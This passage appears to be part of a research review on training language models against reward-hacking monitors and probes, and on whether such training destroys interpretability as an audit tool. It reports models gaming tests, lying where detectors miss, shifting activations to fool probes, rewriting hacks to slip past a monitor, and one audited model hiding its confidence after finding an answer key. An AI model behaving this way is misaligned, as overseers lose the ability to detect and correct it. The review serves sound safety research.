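At $p = 0.35$, the difference must exceed 0.65. The table applies this condition to two simulated monitors and the two real ones, using their accuracy before training.

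| Monitor | Hacks flagged, $R$ | Honest answers flagged, $F$ | $R - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, random errors | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Judge | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The probe was well below 0.65 and the judge was just below it. With a penalty of this size, hacking had the higher expected reward even before the model had adapted to the probe or the judge.

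But the incentive can't fully explain the results. The 70% monitor gave the model no more incentive to be honest than the probe did, and much less than the judge did, yet it suppressed hacking and preserved honest skill at least as well as either. Wong and colleagues made this monitor by flipping the true labels at random, so its mistakes, unlike a real monitor's, had no pattern for the model to learn. The researchers conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will perform during training.

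A comparison of four judges supports this. They did about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

### How large the penalty should be

If the model can't solve a problem at all, $p$ is zero, and even a perfect monitor only lowers the reward for a hack to 0.5, the same as for an honest failure. To make a hack score lower than an honest failure, the penalty has to be larger than the reward for success.

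Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of penalties in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts, such as printing the expected outputs. The model earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus $\lambda$ times a probe's score, which ran from 0 to 1. A shortcut that passed the tests but got a probe score of 1 therefore earned $1 - \lambda$, while an honest failure earned 0. In the runs below, some training problems had faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass.

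| $\lambda$ | Passing answers that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, a detected shortcut still earned half a point more than an honest failure, and the penalty had almost no effect. In a similar experiment without the faulty tests, $\lambda = 2$ was already enough to reduce cheating to 2.4%. The strong penalty also worked on Qwen3-14B, where cheating fell from 95.9% to 4.0% of passing answers. A version of it held cheating below 1% when the researchers tripled the training length on the smaller model.

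Wong and colleagues had less success with a strong penalty. Hacking fell as the monitor's share of the reward rose (the correlation was −0.65), where the share is the average penalty in the first 20 steps divided by the rest of the reward. But when they set the maximum penalty to twice the reward for a correct answer and scaled it with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Nearly every answer lost some points under this scheme, so the reward for solving the problem had little effect.

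The quality of the probes probably explains much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues trained their probe on about 133,000 labelled attempts from the same kind of task. When it compared a cheating and an honest attempt at the same new problem, it scored the cheating one higher about 98% of the time. Wong's coding probe, which wasn't trained on such hacks, did so 84% of the time, though that figure also includes comparisons between attempts at different problems. When Wong's group instead trained a probe on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment, it suppressed hacking too. According to Jiang, a probe penalty also nearly eliminated hacking in the first version of the group's benchmark, *Steering RL Training*, a forum post from December 2025.

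So a penalty can work well if the developer already has many examples of the cheating, but that is a demanding condition, and such a probe may not transfer. On a different coding test, one of Jiang's best detectors scored only 0.634, where 0.5 is chance. Accurate labels seem to be enough, at least in simple cases. In *Countdown-Code*, penalties based on whether the model had actually hacked kept hacking below 20% and preserved honest performance. The reduction carried over to other coding tests, with hacking falling from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another.

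### Attempts count as well as successes

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and drop flagged answers from the update, which Wong and colleagues call screening. This puts less pressure on the model to evade the monitor, but it doesn't penalise the dropped answers. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in reward hacking.

The labels covered only successful hacks, in which the model overrode the tests and its solution was wrong. If it overrode the tests but also solved the problem, the answer stayed in training and earned full reward, which still reinforced overriding tests.

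Jiang and colleagues met the same problem when they trained detectors. If only successful exploits count as exploits in the training data, a model that deletes one failing test but then fails another is labelled innocent. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained this way scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, and several did worse than chance. Detectors trained on attempts scored at least 0.95.

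### Easier problems

The condition $R - F > 1 - p$ also implies that the monitor can be less accurate when the model solves more problems. At $p = 0.2$, a monitor with random errors must be more than 90% accurate for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty, and at $p = 0.5$ it must be more than 75% accurate.

The experimental results match the direction of this effect. On Wong and colleagues' standard coding problems, which the model solved 20% of the time before training, every run without a monitor ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, 60% of these runs ended in hacking, and it started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training hardly changed the result, so the easier problems did not only delay hacking.

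Wu and Tang found much the same in their editable-test environment. Their models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving problems, and returned to rewriting the tests when honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, though the weaker Llama-3.2-3B did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count in each update, both models returned to hacking, and lower limits made them return sooner. The problems stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the scarcity of honest reward contributes to the return to hacking.

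### What the improved designs achieved

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold so that it flagged more answers, and replaced the hardest training problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, and used probes to screen answers instead of penalising them. The table shows how much the rate of hacking changed compared with training without a monitor.

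| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. The probe was still crude, flagging 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others at the chosen threshold. Penalising the flagged answers might have been ruinous, but screening only discarded them.

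The biography probe did poorly because the hallucinations changed. It recognised 68% of the bad answers in the data used to test it, but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking rose sharply. Easier data and screening made its results slightly worse. The improved judge stopped the hacking, but only about 32% of the model's claims were correct, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% for a model trained without the loophole. The researchers also set the thresholds using labelled examples from each environment, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have.

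### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Wu and Tang avoided the need for labelled hacks. They scored each answer along their "shortcut" direction, which came from pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming, and penalised only answers that scored above average for their group. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the group's average, the two versions of their penalty for answers with positive $z$ are

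$$r' = r - \alpha z \qquad \text{and} \qquad r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 2. For a successful hack with $r = 3.5$ and $z = 1$, the subtraction leaves a reward of 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The multiplication makes the reward negative, at about −1.6, although they describe it as a discount.

Without a penalty, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time. Subtraction lowered this to 64.8% and multiplication to 24.9%. For Llama-3.2-3B, multiplication lowered the rate from 78.9% to 15.1%. A penalty from a general-purpose judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did nearly as well as multiplication, lowering the rate to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B.

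Multiplication also cut hacking in Qwen3-4B, the model Wong's group used, from 79.0% to 18.1%. Scoring answers relative to each other may help, because $z$ stays the same if training lowers every answer's score equally. But when all the answers in a group are hacks, those with below-average scores aren't penalised, which might explain some of the remaining hacking.

### Can a penalty alone shift a model's representations?

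A penalty in the reward sends no gradient through the probe. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty can still change the representations the probe reads.

Wong and colleagues found that training with the simple penalty changed the model's representations in a way that lowered the probe's score. They gave the same answers to the trained model and the original, so any difference in score had to come from the representations. The trained model's score was lower by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was concentrated at the layer the probe read and a nearby earlier one. It appeared only after hacking had become common, so it doesn't explain why the penalty failed in the first place.

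They present this as contradicting Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who trained models against deception probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Zhou and Tao (2026) adapted Taufeeque's set-up and describe it in some detail in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. Taufeeque's set-up differs from Wong's in several ways.

| | Taufeeque and colleagues' set-up | Wong and colleagues |
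|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
| Task | Short Python problems with one visible test | Medium and hard LeetCode problems |
| Extra push towards hacking | A small cost for longer code | None |
| What the probe reads | The last token, after an added question about honesty and a fixed "Yes" | All the tokens of the answer |
| Where the score enters | The loss and the reward, in Zhou and Tao's version | The reward only |

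The disagreement seems more likely to come from where the probes read the model's state than from their training data, since Wong's group built their coding probe from four of Taufeeque's datasets. Training reinforces the computation that produced the answer. Wong's probe reads that computation, whereas the other probe reads the model's state after text that someone else supplied. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only where the probe reads. The strength of the penalties also matters. In Taufeeque's experiments, models became honest when both the penalty from the probe and the penalty for drifting from the starting model were high enough.

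The shift does not always occur. Screening with the same probe produced no shift, which suggests that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused it. Jiang and colleagues used their probe's score only in the reward, and the probe still separated cheating from honest answers well at the end of training. However, they measured how well the probe ranked answers, and the ranking can stay accurate even if scores fall overall.

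Wu and Tang compared the shortcut direction in the original model with the direction in models trained without the penalty, and report that it hardly changed, with a cosine of at least 0.99. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the direction in place, but not whether training with the penalty shifts it.

Wong's claim therefore holds for at least one realistic set-up, but how often it holds elsewhere is unknown. It is worth measuring every time, because in one of their runs the share of hacks the probe caught on a separate test set fell from 89% to 48%, even though hacking never took off and the training looked like a complete success. The probe had at first flagged about 60% of the model's answers, all of them innocent, and the model's representations gradually shifted until the probe flagged almost none.

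### Lie detectors in preference training

A developer can keep the probe further away from the model by using it only to label training data. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant about rumoured problems, and the deceptive answer hides a recent content filter failure. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples, using the activations of the original Llama-3.1-8B. They then simulated people choosing between the two answers, who valued an undetected lie at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1.

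If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies at random, a lie earns an average reward of $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$, which is less than the truth earns once $t$ exceeds a third. But in reinforcement learning with GRPO, the trained model lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The model had evidently learned to favour the kinds of lies the detector missed, which fits Wong's finding that systematic errors do more harm than random ones. It couldn't have evaded the detector by shifting its representations, because the detector never read them during training.

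When the detector caught 95% of lies, the model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its answers. DPO was less sensitive to how many lies the detector caught, and models trained with it lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to a lack of exploration, because a model never tries out its own answers during DPO training.

Keeping the model close to an honest starting model also helped. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model led to undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, a training method that explores little, such as DPO, and a strong drift penalty. They doubt that a penalty that strong is practical for the largest models, whose developers use ever weaker ones.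 Their data had no measure of how useful an honest answer was, so we can't tell from these experiments how much these precautions would reduce quality.

### Steering the finished model instead

Some of these problems disappear if the probe plays no part in training. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, steered Qwen3.5-27B while it worked on programming tasks whose tests were impossible to pass honestly. One of their methods caps the activations along a hacking direction $v$ of length 1:

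$$h' = h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \tau)\, v$$

An activation along the direction drops to the threshold $\tau$ if it exceeds $\tau$, and otherwise doesn't change. For example, if $\tau = 2$, an activation of 5 becomes 2, and an activation of 1 stays at 1.

Without steering, the model reward-hacked 27% of the time. Capping reduced this to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Adding a vector that the researchers optimised directly for honest behaviour reduced it to zero. But giving the model written principles against reward hacking reduced it to 2%, so steering has yet to show a clear advantage on these tasks. Meek and colleagues expect the written principles to become less effective in very long sessions, where they may no longer be in the model's context.

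The timing of the steering seems to matter. Wu and Tang suppressed their shortcut direction while the model was writing answers during reinforcement learning, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 72.3% of the time afterwards. The model had many training updates in which it could learn to work around the edit, which can't happen if steering starts after training is finished. But the developer then has to keep steering for as long as the model is in use, and the underlying habit stays in its parameters.

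## Does training on internals ruin them as an independent check?

When a probe fails during training, the developer loses a training run. Critics of training on internals worry about a bigger loss, that of interpretability tools as an independent check. They want to reserve these tools for auditing finished models, much as researchers hold back some data to test what a model has learned. Goodfire's McGrath associates this plan with *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

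### Why a clean reading can lose its value

An audit needs evidence that has not itself been optimised by training. Outputs are poor evidence of a model's motives, because training rewards outputs that look good whatever the motives behind them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) contrasts outputs with activations and with the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Training usually shapes activations and the chain of thought only indirectly, through the answers they lead to, so they may still contain signs of an intention to misbehave after those signs have disappeared from the outputs.

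If a developer trains a model to score low on a deception probe, the result could be an honest model or a deceptive one that the probe can't detect. The table gives invented numbers for 100 models trained with the same recipe. In the second row, training on the probe makes half of the detectably deceptive models honest and the other half undetectable.

| Use of the probe | Honest | Deceptive and detectable | Deceptive and undetectable | Deceptive among those that pass |
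|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for auditing | 80 | 18 | 2 | 2 of 82 (2.4%) |
| In training | 89 | 0 | 11 | 11 of 100 (11%) |

Training on the probe nearly halves the number of deceptive models, but a clean reading becomes much less reassuring.

A commenter under the forum post *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* worked out when the trade is worth making. Let $p_c$ be the share of models that are misaligned and detectable, and $p_u$ the share that are misaligned and undetectable. A developer who trains new models until one passes the audit ends up with a misaligned one with probability $p_u/(1-p_c)$. Training on the tool does better only if the share of misaligned models it leaves, $q_u$, is smaller:

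$$q_u < \frac{p_u}{1-p_c}$$

In the example, training would have to fix almost 98% of the detectable cases. But this comparison assumes that new training runs are affordable and independent. If a recipe makes every model deceptive in the same way, discarding models doesn't help. The post's author also objected that real models are not simply aligned or misaligned, and that what matters is how training changes one model that sometimes misbehaves.

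In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested how well a monitor withstands repeated attempts to evade it. The monitor read transcripts, not activations. Anthropic took reward hacks that the monitor reliably detected and had the model rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of the hacks as severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor, but the test would be more realistic if it did.

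### "The most forbidden technique"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz gave the practice its popular name, "the most forbidden technique". His rule is that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that method.

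In 2026 people applied the label to Goodfire, first over its plans for intentional design and then over Silico, its platform for training language models. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a research review written in response, the Silico announcement included a reproduction of Goodfire's hallucination training, and people on Twitter quickly joked that someone had finally built the forbidden thing.

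A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* complained more specifically that Goodfire would help frontier companies train on internals for money. Nanda doubted it. He counted about five possible customers, all able to rediscover the methods themselves, and didn't expect any of them to pay much more than $25 million. He thought companies that fine-tune open models were a likelier market. The commenter couldn't see where else investors expected more than $1.2 billion in profit to come from, but was relieved and decided to wait to see who the customers were. OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an outside assessor, but that doesn't show that OpenAI trains on internals.

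### Testing with different tools

McGrath mainly proposes training with some tools and auditing with others. Training tools run at every step, so they must take little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. An audit happens once, so Goodfire could reserve slower, more flexible methods for it, such as activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) and AI agents that investigate a model at length.

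*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another candidate for an independent check. One language model, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A tool like this might still detect a concept whose representation has moved away from the direction a probe reads.

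The split works only if the tools fail in different cases. Suppose tools A and B each detect 90 of 100 deceptive models. If their misses are unrelated, B will detect about 9 of the 10 models that A misses. If they mostly miss the same models, B might detect only 2. Training on A favours the models that A misses, so the developer needs to know B's detection rate on those models, which may be far below its overall 90%. The review of the forbidden technique acknowledges that this is difficult to measure, because two tools can miss the same cases or lose accuracy together during training. McGrath also notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical.

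One result in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, recounted in *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, shows how different probes can fail together. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming problems where hard-coding the expected result earned the most reward. The scores of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The drop included new probes trained after the reinforcement learning, and occurred even when no probe affected the reward. The models seem to have stopped representing hard-coding as dishonest, since the share of answers that defended it as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%.

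A new probe trained on examples of hard-coding still detected it perfectly. But an auditor needs labelled examples of the misbehaviour to build such a probe, and audits are most needed for problems nobody has labelled. So a tool may still become less accurate even if it is kept out of training.

### Fixed and retrained probes

Nanda thinks a probe that stays fixed during training does less harm than one the developer retrains, say, every 100 steps. Once the model has moved a concept to a direction the fixed probe doesn't detect, training stops pushing it to move, and the developer can probably find it with a new probe. If the developer keeps retraining the probe, training pushes the model to make the concept undetectable by any probe of that kind. Nanda adds that retraining would probably also make the method more effective.

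A commenter disputed this. The model may really improve, it may shift its representations so that a new probe still works, or it may shift them so that no new probe works. If a new probe has worked after one such shift, the same may well happen again, and the commenter saw no reason why a shift that defeats every new probe should now be more likely. The commenter therefore argued that anyone willing to take that risk the first time should be willing to take it again. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

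Both can be right, because the odds can stay the same in each round of training while the total risk grows over many rounds. For example, each round might have a 10% chance of fixing the behaviour and a 2% chance of making it unreadable. Otherwise, the model shifts to a form that a new probe can read.

| Probe | Behaviour fixed | Still misbehaves, readable | Still misbehaves, unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
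| Fixed, one round | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Retrained until one of the two happens | 83% | 0% | 17% |

In this example, retraining fixes far more models but leaves many more that an audit would miss.

The experimental evidence doesn't settle the question. In Taufeeque's experiments, retraining the probe at intervals made little difference to how often models became honest. Representations can also change to evade a fixed probe, even when no gradients pass through it. In a study by Gupta and Jenner, reinforcement learning rewarded models for harmful answers that evaded a probe. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so that part came from changed activations rather than different wording.

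The commenter who disagreed with Nanda has also proposed recalculating the probe from honest and deceptive examples at every training step, rather than keeping it fixed, and letting gradients flow through that calculation. Moving the concept to a new direction would then not help the model evade the probe, because the probe would follow it. The model might still encode the concept in a form that no linear probe can read. Nobody has reported a test of this proposal.

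### Editing activations

Steering and ablation during training don't train the model to lower a detector's score. Nanda expects internals to be most useful for this kind of work, where the aim is to favour one way of generalising over another. Goodfire's rule against fighting backprop rests on similar reasoning. One critic replied that when Goodfire selects among the labelled parts of a gradient, the training pressure moves to the parts nobody has labelled or fully understood. BLOCK-EM's results fit that worry, since misalignment came back while the blocked features stayed suppressed.

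Preventative steering can also mislead an auditor who uses the same direction as a monitor. In Grant's experiments, the steered model was further from the evil vector than the original model, yet it gave far more evil answers. An auditor who compared the two models along that vector would have wrongly judged the steered model less evil. Editing activations may do less damage than using a probe's output as a reward, but the developer still needs to audit with something other than the direction used in training.

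### All training optimises a proxy

All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, so Nanda considers it "an isolated demand for rigor" to rule out only the proxies based on internals.

A commenter replied that if training on outputs teaches a model to hide bad behaviour, an investigator can still check the reasoning, and then the activations that produced it. If training on activations hides the behaviour there too, the investigator has nothing left to check. Nanda answered that some methods of reading internals could keep working when others fail. Linear probes might fail while activation oracles still work, or a probe for one concept might fail while others remain accurate.

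*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues on similar grounds that training on probes is safer than training on the chain of thought. If a model stops writing down its intentions, no monitor that reads the text can recover them, but a new probe may still find a representation that has moved within the activations. The review also points out that people can read reasoning directly, so damaging it deprives auditors of something they already use.

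*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* also proposes auditing an earlier version of the model. It would let a company train on interpretability tools if the company evaluated the version from before that training, trusted the new version no more than the old one, and made both equally available. The test of the old version stays valid, but it can't reveal anything the later training introduced.

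### Shaping desires without reshaping beliefs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks the simple objection is entirely right about the usual case but that a different kind of system could avoid it. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe in a training loop does. Yet people don't generally learn to deceive themselves about their friends' suffering.

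Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In a simplified version, a list of numbers $b$ represents what a person believes about a plan, and the weights $w$ represent what the person wants. The plan's appeal is then

$$\text{appeal} = w \cdot b$$

Prediction errors update your beliefs, $b$, while reward updates only your desires, $w$. If you learn that a plan would hurt your friend, the bad feeling changes $w$ and makes such plans less attractive. It doesn't directly change $b$, so it can't train you to stop representing the harm. In a language model, the same training updates the parameters behind both beliefs and desires, so penalizing a probe's output can change the representation that the probe measures.

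Byrnes doesn't think the separation is foolproof. If a system happens to find a way of deceiving people that the detector misses, reward will still reinforce it. People also get around their own compassion indirectly, as when someone upset by news of a famine stops reading the news. Byrnes thinks the approach is worth studying but might not work.

A commenter suggested that gradient routing might offer a language-model version, by letting rewards based on internals change only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters or how to create them without hurting its performance.

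### The argument that alignment will need internals

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that training on internals will become the main way to align models, because training on outputs rewards good and bad motives equally when they produce the same answer. It judges a method by how much misalignment it removes relative to how much interpretability it destroys. From worst to best, it ranks sending gradients through a probe, using the probe's score as a reward, reading a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation. But it expects that separation to be hard to build into language models trained in the usual stages.

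It argues for using a probe's score as a reward with an example of 32 answers, 16 of which an accurate probe flags as reward hacks. Nearly all of the other 16 must be honest, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces honesty. But when gradients flow through the probe, training can change the score much more easily by slightly rotating one representation than by changing a complex behaviour.

The argument is good for the first updates but weaker for long training. Suppose 15 of the 16 unflagged answers are honest attempts and one is a kind of hack that the probe always misses. If a fifth of the honest attempts succeed, they earn three rewards and the hack earns one. But the average reward is 0.2 for an honest attempt and 1 for the hack, so the hack becomes more common with each round. Random misses wouldn't build up this way, because they don't favour any particular kind of hack.

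The post also concedes that its reasoning probably fails against a superintelligence that actively tries to subvert the probe.

### Would laboratories wait for evidence?

One commenter on Nanda's essay expected developers to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behaviour. The commenter called this an inverted burden of proof and cited the chain of thought as a precedent. Anthropic originally optimised against the chain of thought. OpenAI published a paper showing that such training leads to obfuscation, but still used a method that, in the commenter's view, risks the same problem without measuring it.

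Nanda thought outsiders could easily test whether a method causes obfuscation, and said he would probably assign the work to a junior researcher. It would be harder to show that the method had damaged a tool that mattered. People can read a chain of thought and see why it's useful, but he didn't think researchers had shown an important use for internals yet, beyond probes that detect misuse.

They also disagreed about how hard the engineering would be. A developer would have to run the probe while the model writes its answers, or process every finished answer a second time. Nanda expected companies to resist this because failures in a big training run are expensive. The commenter who thought it would take a few days argued that a probe needs so little memory and computation that it would be unlikely to disrupt anything else. Nanda agreed that adding a probe's score to the reward would be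 the easier case, but expected retraining the probe mid-run to be much more awkward. If a probe did solve reward hacking at scale, a large developer would have good reason to do either, so engineering difficulty will keep probes out of training only temporarily.

### What frontier developers report

No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that it trains production models on their activations. Anthropic reports that it did not train Mythos Preview against monitoring of activations or the chain of thought, with two exceptions, both involving the chain of thought. Filters that had access to the reasoning screened some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error exposed the reasoning to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

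Anthropic uses its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment as a test set. When one of these reveals a problem, researchers build a separate, simple evaluation that recreates it and use that to develop a fix. The training data for the fix come from a third source. The audits and monitoring therefore influence training only through people who try to find the cause. A commenter under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* proposed a similar approach for internals, in which developers watch a reward-hacking feature, stop training when it rises, repair the faulty environments and restart from a point before the rise. A hack that the feature misses could survive by chance, but training would never reward the model for hiding it.

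Such policies are easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the 8% error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a separate, smaller error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. At a rate of 8%, the chance of missing it would be $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000.

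Anthropic's August report disclosed further exposure of reasoning to grading, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI has also accidentally graded some reasoning and found no large effect, but *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, also by Redwood, concludes that the evidence doesn't rule out serious damage. Activations are probably harder to expose this way, since reward code normally receives only text.

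Audits now make some use of internals. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic "experimented with" activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and maps of how features influence one another. It also ran most of its important evaluations with and without steering the model away from representations of being tested. The June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* also includes interpretability analyses in its alignment summary.

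*The Story So Far* describes a case from the Mythos Preview audit where internals revealed something the output hid. The model came across an answer key by accident and then gave the right answer with low confidence. An activation verbalizer's description of the model's internal state included the idea that high confidence would "look suspicious". This is some evidence against Nanda's view that internals had not yet done anything important in audits, although a verbalizer's descriptions can be false.

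The same audit shows how easily a developer could misuse such readings in training. When the model took overly aggressive actions, features for security risks and unsafe code became active. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped it recognise actions it should avoid.

Anthropic bases its overall judgement on evidence from behaviour, capabilities and training as well as internals. Its sabotage report for Opus 4.6 explains that the company doesn't yet understand its models' internal states well enough to rely on them for a definitive assessment. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* likewise argues against expecting interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards.
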